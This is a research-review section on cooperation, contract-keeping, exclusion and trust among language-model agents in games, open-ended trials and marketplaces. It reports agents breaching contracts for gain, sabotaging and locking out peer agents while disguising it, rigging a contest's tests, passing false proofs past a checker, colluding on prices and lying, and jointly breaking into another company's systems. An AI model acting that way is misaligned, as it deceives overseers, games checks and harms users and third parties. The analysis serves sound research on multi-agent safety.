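### Contracts that nobody enforces

The contracts in CoopEval work because the game collects the payments. Without enforcement, the contract described above would be only a promise to pay 2 points, and a selfish defector could keep all 3 of its points.

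*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, August 2026) studies agreements between a customer and a caterer, who negotiate in ordinary language and then carry out their contract over 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production. Prices change, ingredients spoil and some of the caterer's orders arrive incomplete. Nothing forces either side to keep its word, and they can't talk to each other once the contract begins.

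The researchers measured compliance separately from negotiating skill by giving 180 ready-made contracts to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol and telling each model to maximise its own payoff. The models' partners were programs, including one that kept the contract until its partner broke it and then stopped dealing, and another that never paid or delivered anything.

With the cooperative program, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90% as a customer. It usually paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment, which made its payoff about 6% higher than an honest customer's. It kept to the contract in 83% of its turns, about the same as a customer that skips only the last of six payments. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6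 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients and then stopped. These models kept to the contract while it was in their interest, like the deviators in Diplomacy that waited until their partners could hardly retaliate.

Breaches remained common even under contracts that were easy to fulfil, so difficult terms don't explain them. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

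The same models were good at protecting themselves. When a partner broke the contract first, they broke it too in 89.5–100% of games, though some were slow to react. As a supplier to a customer that never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 units on average before it gave up, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. Retaliation and refusal are nearly the same in this setting, because a supplier that stops delivering to a customer that doesn't pay has also ended the trade.

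Even without enforcement, a contract sets out what each side should do and when. It also makes a breach easier to recognise, so an agent can stop dealing with a cheat before losing more. But it doesn't protect the supplier at the end, when the customer has its food and the supplier has nothing left to withhold.

Telling models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13% of games without added enforcement. The models also earned less. As suppliers given both instructions, they earned much less than the cooperative program, so they were managing the business badly as well as giving up the profits of cheating.

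Contracts could prevent some mistaken refusals by setting out what happens after an innocent failure, such as carrying missing dishes over to the next delivery or reducing the next payment. Only the supplier sees its stock, its prices and what has spoiled, so the customer can't tell bad luck from cheating. A supplier that tried to keep a contract the models had negotiated had, on average, about a 90% chance of fulfilling it. A customer that ended the deal after any shortfall would therefore drop an honest supplier in roughly one contract in ten. Yet the models left out such clauses unless Sajja and colleagues prompted them to include some, and the added clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. The researchers' main results cover breaches, but not how often a language model abandoned an honest partner by mistake.

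### Donor games and shared resources

Earlier experiments with populations of language models had no enforceable agreements. In 2025, Vallinder and Hughes had models play a donor game, in which one player decides whether to help another. According to Tewolde and colleagues, each model saw only how its partner, and the chain of earlier partners behind that partner, had acted in the previous round, and it played only with copies of itself. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when models with different habits meet.

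In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which several agents share a resource such as a fishing ground. In each round they discuss how much everyone should take, and then each agent decides for itself. If they take too much, the resource runs out.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim to test how one uncooperative member affects a group of four. This agent followed one of six strategies, such as grabbing as much as possible, making false promises, threatening the others or hoarding for fear that the others would. Another language model wrote the agent's plan in advance and revised it after every round. Each run lasted at most 12 rounds, and the table averages results over all six strategies.

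| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Collected per agent, all cooperative | Collected per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 6.0 | 120 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 5.2 | 120 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 51 | 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

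When no agent was told to defect, only the two GPT models made the resource last all 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, their groups collected less than half as much. Mistral 7B used up the resource in the first round even without an uncooperative agent, so a group can also fail through incompetence.

Agents that took as much as they could from the start destroyed the resource fastest. Agents with a strategy of punishment did the least damage, because they retaliated only if another agent took too much. But their retaliation could be drastic. In one sample plan, if another agent takes 15 units in a single round, the punisher takes 40 in every round that follows. This hurts the innocent agents as much as the guilty one, because overfishing harms everyone who shares the resource.

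Exclusion would target the saboteur more precisely, but the agents had no way to exclude anyone, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues didn't test any other remedy. As a rough calculation, if three GPT-4.1 mini agents could keep the saboteur out and still collect 120 units each, they would have 360 between them. With the saboteur present, all four agents together collected about 191.

However, agents that share a resource can gain by excluding an honest member, whereas in the donation game A loses 1.5 when it refuses an honest partner, so it has a reason to avoid false alarms. If three agents exclude an honest fourth from a fishing ground, they can divide its share and collect 160 each instead of 120. They would therefore gain from a false accusation, and a population that let a majority exclude anyone might lose honest members even if its agents judged each other perfectly.

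### Leaving a partner

Few experiments with language models let agents leave a partner. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) describes one in which six copies of a model, divided into two teams of three, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Either player could end a match after any round and move on to its next opponent. Each agent had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, too few to play every match to the end, so rounds played with a defector left fewer for better partners.

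The researchers varied whom the agents played and what they were trying to achieve. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

| Model | Play everyone for a high personal score | Play only the other team for a high team score | Play everyone for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that combining repeated interaction with competition between teams made two of the three models more cooperative. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates, where the prompt gave agents a direct reason to help each other because they were also trying to raise their team's score, so the agents may simply have been following the prompt.

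Agents could leave their partners in every version of the tournament, so the results don't show how this option affected cooperation. Tonini and Galke don't report how often agents left, or whether the partners they left would have cooperated in later rounds. Leaving can also distort the cooperation rate, which counts only the rounds that agents play. If half of all pairs cooperate for ten rounds, while in the other half both agents defect and split up after one round, about 91% of all moves are cooperative.

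*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system that links reputation to whom agents meet. Each agent records its own reputation and those of its peers, and reputations arise from information the agents exchange. The network of connections between agents changes over time and determines whom each is likely to meet. Such a system could isolate cheats, but it could also isolate an honest agent. If false information about that agent spread and others dropped their connections to it, it would have few chances to prove them wrong. Judging the system therefore requires knowing how isolated agents would have treated those that avoided them.

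None of the experiments with results reported above measured this. In CoopEval and the shared-resource study, agents couldn't refuse anyone. In the contracting study and the Danish tournament, they could stop dealing with a partner, but the researchers didn't count how many abandoned partners would have cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues cite theoretical work on games in which players can leave a partner for a new one, but didn't test such a game with language models.

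The missing measurement should be easier to make with language models than with people, because researchers can copy a model along with everything it has seen. Whenever one agent refused another, researchers could copy both and have the copies play the refused match while the originals carried on. The share of these matches in which both copies cooperated would estimate the share of refusals that were mistaken.

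## Open-ended trials and deployed systems

In a controlled game, the rules define which moves count as cooperation and which as defection. Language-model agents that share a computer system or a market have to work this out for themselves, and they can misjudge whether another agent has wronged them. Some trials now let agents choose their own actions for hours or weeks. These trials can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put into a game, but they are weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is or what causes it, because most have few runs and vary many things at once.

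### Mistaking conflicting orders for hostility

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an open-ended trial in which the company told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the server side of the same application, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Their instructions conflicted because the application could run only one version. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, an unusually large number for an open-ended trial.

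Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised what they were doing. This looks like a spiral of mutual fear that began with real harm, since the agents were in fact undoing each other's work and were mistaken only about the reason.

The reason matters because retaliation works only on an agent that can decide to stop. An agent with orders to install its own version will treat sabotage as another obstacle to remove and as proof that the others are hostile. Refusing to deal with the others wouldn't have helped either, because all three needed the same server.

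Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all of them agreed on a way to settle the conflict
- without a settlement.

With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never ended. Agents made peace when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than bad intentions. In many of these episodes, they left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. The fighting also ended when agents were passive, but this left the server to the most stubborn agent.

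Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests, because Anthropic counts as truces some episodes in which one agent first won by force and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner. The three agents were copies of one model, so each could guess the others' reasoning from its own. Agents from different companies might take longer to realise that nobody meant harm.

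A truce between agents can also fail the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest over which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although they could have asked the users to decide.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, subtler mistakes could set off such conflicts. He also notes that designers' goals can conflict, since an agent that is hard to exploit may be quick to escalate.

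### Agents that keep out of each other's way

In another of Anthropic's trials, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often proposed conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely on files it had written itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents completed most of their changes while also working on files they shared with others.

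Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by working apart. If Anthropic had measured only the share of completed changes, they would have seemed to work together well, much as two groups of cooperators that refuse each other can have a perfect cooperation rate. It isn't clear that they lost anything by working apart, since dividing up the work can be sensible and the games were poor whichever model built them. There is also no sign that they did so because they distrusted each other.

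How much agents lose by working apart depends on the task. Anthropic also had agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, either independently or as a group of 45 with a shared forum. In the parts of the code that both methods covered, they found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computation, but only 12 flaws were the same, so each method found many that the other missed.

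### A lying source and a lone informant

Agents also have to decide whether to believe each other, and Anthropic tested this in two ways. In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted programs, called scouts, that each saw part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

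In the second test, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed which was right. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin flip, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

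More suspicion would help in the first test and hurt in the second. A single liar can't mislead an agent that ignores every unconfirmed report, but that agent will also ignore the one informant who knows the decisive fact. An agent that believes every report would learn the fact, but a single liar could mislead it.

A better rule is to judge a source only by the reports that others can check. Anthropic used a similar rule for comparison in the first test, which was to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it. The rule would do no harm in the second test, because a private fact can point to a different choice without contradicting anything the others know.

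| Rule | One source lies | One agent knows the decisive fact |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | The liar misleads the agent | The group chooses correctly if the informant speaks up |
| Ignore unconfirmed reports | The lies have no effect | The group chooses wrongly |
| Ignore sources that two others have contradicted | The lies have no effect once the liar is caught | The group chooses correctly if the informant speaks up |

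The third rule fails against a liar that tells the truth whenever others can check and lies only when they can't. An agent then has to weigh the report against what it already knows. Suppose the shared facts make option X right with probability 0.8, and an informant reports a fact that, if true, proves that Y is right. Let $t$ be the probability that the report is true, and assume that a false report says nothing about which option is better. Y is then the better choice when

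$$t + 0.2(1-t) > 0.5, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad t > 0.375.$$

The group should therefore follow this informant even if it thinks the report is more likely false than true. But if a wrong choice of Y would do much more damage than a wrong choice of X, the group should require a higher probability that the report is true.

A group can fail the second test because of distrust, but also because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it or doesn't press the point, and more trusting listeners wouldn't solve that. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can get better at spotting liars without becoming worse at listening to a lone informant. Anthropic compares this to human courts, which discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness.

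### Denouncing cheats without the power to stop them

Agents that correctly identify a cheat may still be unable to do anything about it. In September 2026 Google DeepMind published an experiment in which 100 agents, all running on its model Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, reports that the agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that cheats would get no credit.

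The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent discovered a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. Over the next 27 minutes the method spread through the library, and the group used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Nine agents cheated readily and five more cheated after some hesitation. Another 24 refused to cheat and objected, and the remaining 62 never noticed.

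The five that changed their minds had seen false proofs enter the library, so some of them thought the threatened penalty was a bluff. They were also losing the competition. A problem left the pool as soon as any agent had an accepted solution, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a cheat that had put in far less effort.

The objectors warned others in private and in public, filed bug reports, proposed fixes and demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit. The Indian Express's *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* adds that the objectors audited the false proofs and used the same channels that had spread the cheating. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the feedback channel at the time, and the agents couldn't formally dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted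 it.

One objector announced that it would stop working until the organisers restored the integrity of the project. This was a form of refusal, but it didn't hurt the cheats, because they didn't need partners. All the agents drew problems from one pool, so an honest agent that stopped working left more for the cheats.

The objections left a record of who had cheated and how, which could help people correct the results later. But some of the agents that reported the flaw had also exploited it, so objecting wasn't a reliable sign of honesty.

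The objectors outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14, so they would have won a vote among the agents that knew what was happening. The DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences, and collective rules for settling disputes. A first step would be to let agents suspend a disputed solution and return the problem to the pool until someone had checked it. This would remove the cheat's advantage, and a false accusation would delay an honest agent rather than exclude it from the project.

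This case study used a single model, so the proportions of cheats and objectors may differ in other groups. The agents could also identify false proofs with some confidence because mathematics has clear standards. It is harder to determine whether a supplier who delivers late was unlucky or acted in bad faith.

### A vote to exclude

Agents that can exclude others may use that power badly. In September 2026 the startup Emergence released the results of Emergence World 2, a 16-day simulation with seven initially identical worlds, each run by different models. Emergence subjected the agents to phishing attacks and misinformation, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). In one scenario, the agents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

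The vote is a drastic form of exclusion. It would be worrying if the false information had led to it, but the published account doesn't establish whether it did, or whether the agent had done anything to deserve it. To find out, researchers would need to run the same world many times with and without the misinformation, and check what the condemned agent had done.

Fortune (2026) reported that in the first edition, in May, the world run by Claude became a largely stable democracy with no crime, while the one run by Grok recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. A gap that large may reflect a real difference between the models, or it may stem from a single early theft or accusation, which can change everything that follows in a society of interacting agents. One run per model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

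Emergence also has a commercial interest in the result. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, its description of the first edition, is hosted on a website that advertises "verified, governed" agents to businesses, and alarming behaviour by ungoverned agents helps to sell them. The simulation is best treated as a demonstration that agents can vote to exclude one of their own. It doesn't show how often they would do so or how often they would be right.

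### When cooperation harms outsiders

The cooperation described so far has mostly been worth protecting, but agents can also cooperate at the expense of a third party. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each ran a shop, paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

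Competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price, so matching prices don't prove collusion. Colluding sellers keep the price well above cost. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites clearer evidence of silent collusion from simulated markets. Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose.

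A cartel holds together in the same way as any other cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose four sellers with costs of 10 agree to charge 14, and 100 customers each buy one item a week from whoever is cheapest. The sellers make a profit of 400 between them, or 100 each. A seller that charged a penny less would win every customer and make almost 400 in a week. If the others then cut their price to 10 for good, it would earn nothing afterwards. With a continuation probability of $\delta$, the agreement holds when

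$$\frac{100}{1-\delta} \ge 400, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \ge 0.75.$$

For $n$ sellers the threshold is $1 - 1/n$, which rises from about 0.67 with three sellers to about 0.88 with eight.

The cartel would do well on every measure of stable cooperation because its members keep their word, deter betrayal and earn more than they would by competing. But customers pay 400 more a week than they would under competition. A seller that undercuts the others betrays its partners, and one that refuses to join turns down partners that would have cooperated, yet both make customers better off. Measures of fragmentation therefore need to include the effects on outsiders, or they will count refusing to join a cartel as a loss.

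Copies of one model may find it especially easy to collude, because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. But similarity doesn't guarantee stable cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. A population of copies could start refusing partners just as suddenly, and few agents would judge the situation differently.

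Efforts to protect agents from exploitation can also contribute to collusion. Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Because it removed both at once, we can't tell which was responsible.

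Agents can collude on more than prices. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to others. Refusing to cooperate would have been better in this case, but Anderson, writing in late August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack.

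### Marketplaces and registries

Agents that trade for different owners have few of the safeguards people rely on. Anthropic points out that an agent new to a market has no reputation at stake, no court to hear its complaint, and no colleagues who remember how it behaved before.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace called Project Deal, in which Claude agents negotiated real purchases and sales for 69 of its employees without human intervention. Baronchelli reports that in some runs each employee had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with the stronger model got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Employees with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage, and they rated the fairness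 of their deals almost exactly the same as the others did.

This can happen without anyone breaking a promise, so a record of betrayals wouldn't reveal it. A seller could refuse a bad offer only by recognising that it was bad, which required knowing what a better agent could have got. Because the participants were colleagues and every agent was a Claude model, the marketplace is a poor guide to how agents would treat strangers or respond to fraud.

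Agents may also reject partners they don't distrust. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products or academic papers, some described by people and others by language models. The models preferred the descriptions written by language models, and did so more strongly than human judges. An agent that chose suppliers this way would pass over honest people who wrote their own advertisements, and the lost trades would still count as fragmentation.

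Public registries could give agents a reputation to lose. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, specifies registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. These registries make it possible to look up an unfamiliar agent, but they don't ensure that feedback is honest or that agents act on it. If one owner can cheaply register many agents, the feedback is vulnerable to the false praise and fake identities that undermine other reputation systems.

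The number of registered agents does not show whether a registry protects cooperation. Measuring that would require records of how often agents refuse a partner because of its score, how often the partners they accept keep their word, and how refused partners behave when other agents deal with them. The last of these could still mislead, because agents willing to deal with a low-scoring partner may choose safer deals or watch it more closely. A marketplace could get a better estimate by asking agents to accept a small random share of the deals they would have refused, and compensating them for any losses. The share of these deals in which the partner cooperated would estimate how often agents refuse partners who would have cooperated.

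### AI Village

Such a record is useful only if agents consult it, and in AI Village, a project that has run for more than a year, they often don't. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the project. It began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. The agents have their own computers, share a group chat, email and documents, and pursue goals such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich compares the project to a field site rather than a controlled experiment, so we can use it to identify ways trust might fail, but not to estimate how often it does.

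The agents write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, and they record lessons they later have to relearn. They can now search the Village's whole history, but they still don't do so routinely. They could likewise fail to read a public list of cheaters.

An agent's memory of its partners may also be unreliable. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to save in its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. It tends to keep its conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning behind them. Agents sometimes fill gaps with plausible inventions, which other agents then repeat and build on. Several agents may therefore seem to confirm a claim independently when all of them got it from the same mistaken note.

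Suppose A records that B delivered one order late because B's server had crashed. After the notes are condensed a few times, they might contain only the judgment that B is unreliable. A can no longer tell whether B cheated or had an accident, or whether it happened once or ten times, so it can't apply a rule such as forgiving the first two failures. If A passes its conclusion on, other agents may also refuse to deal with B, without evidence they could check.
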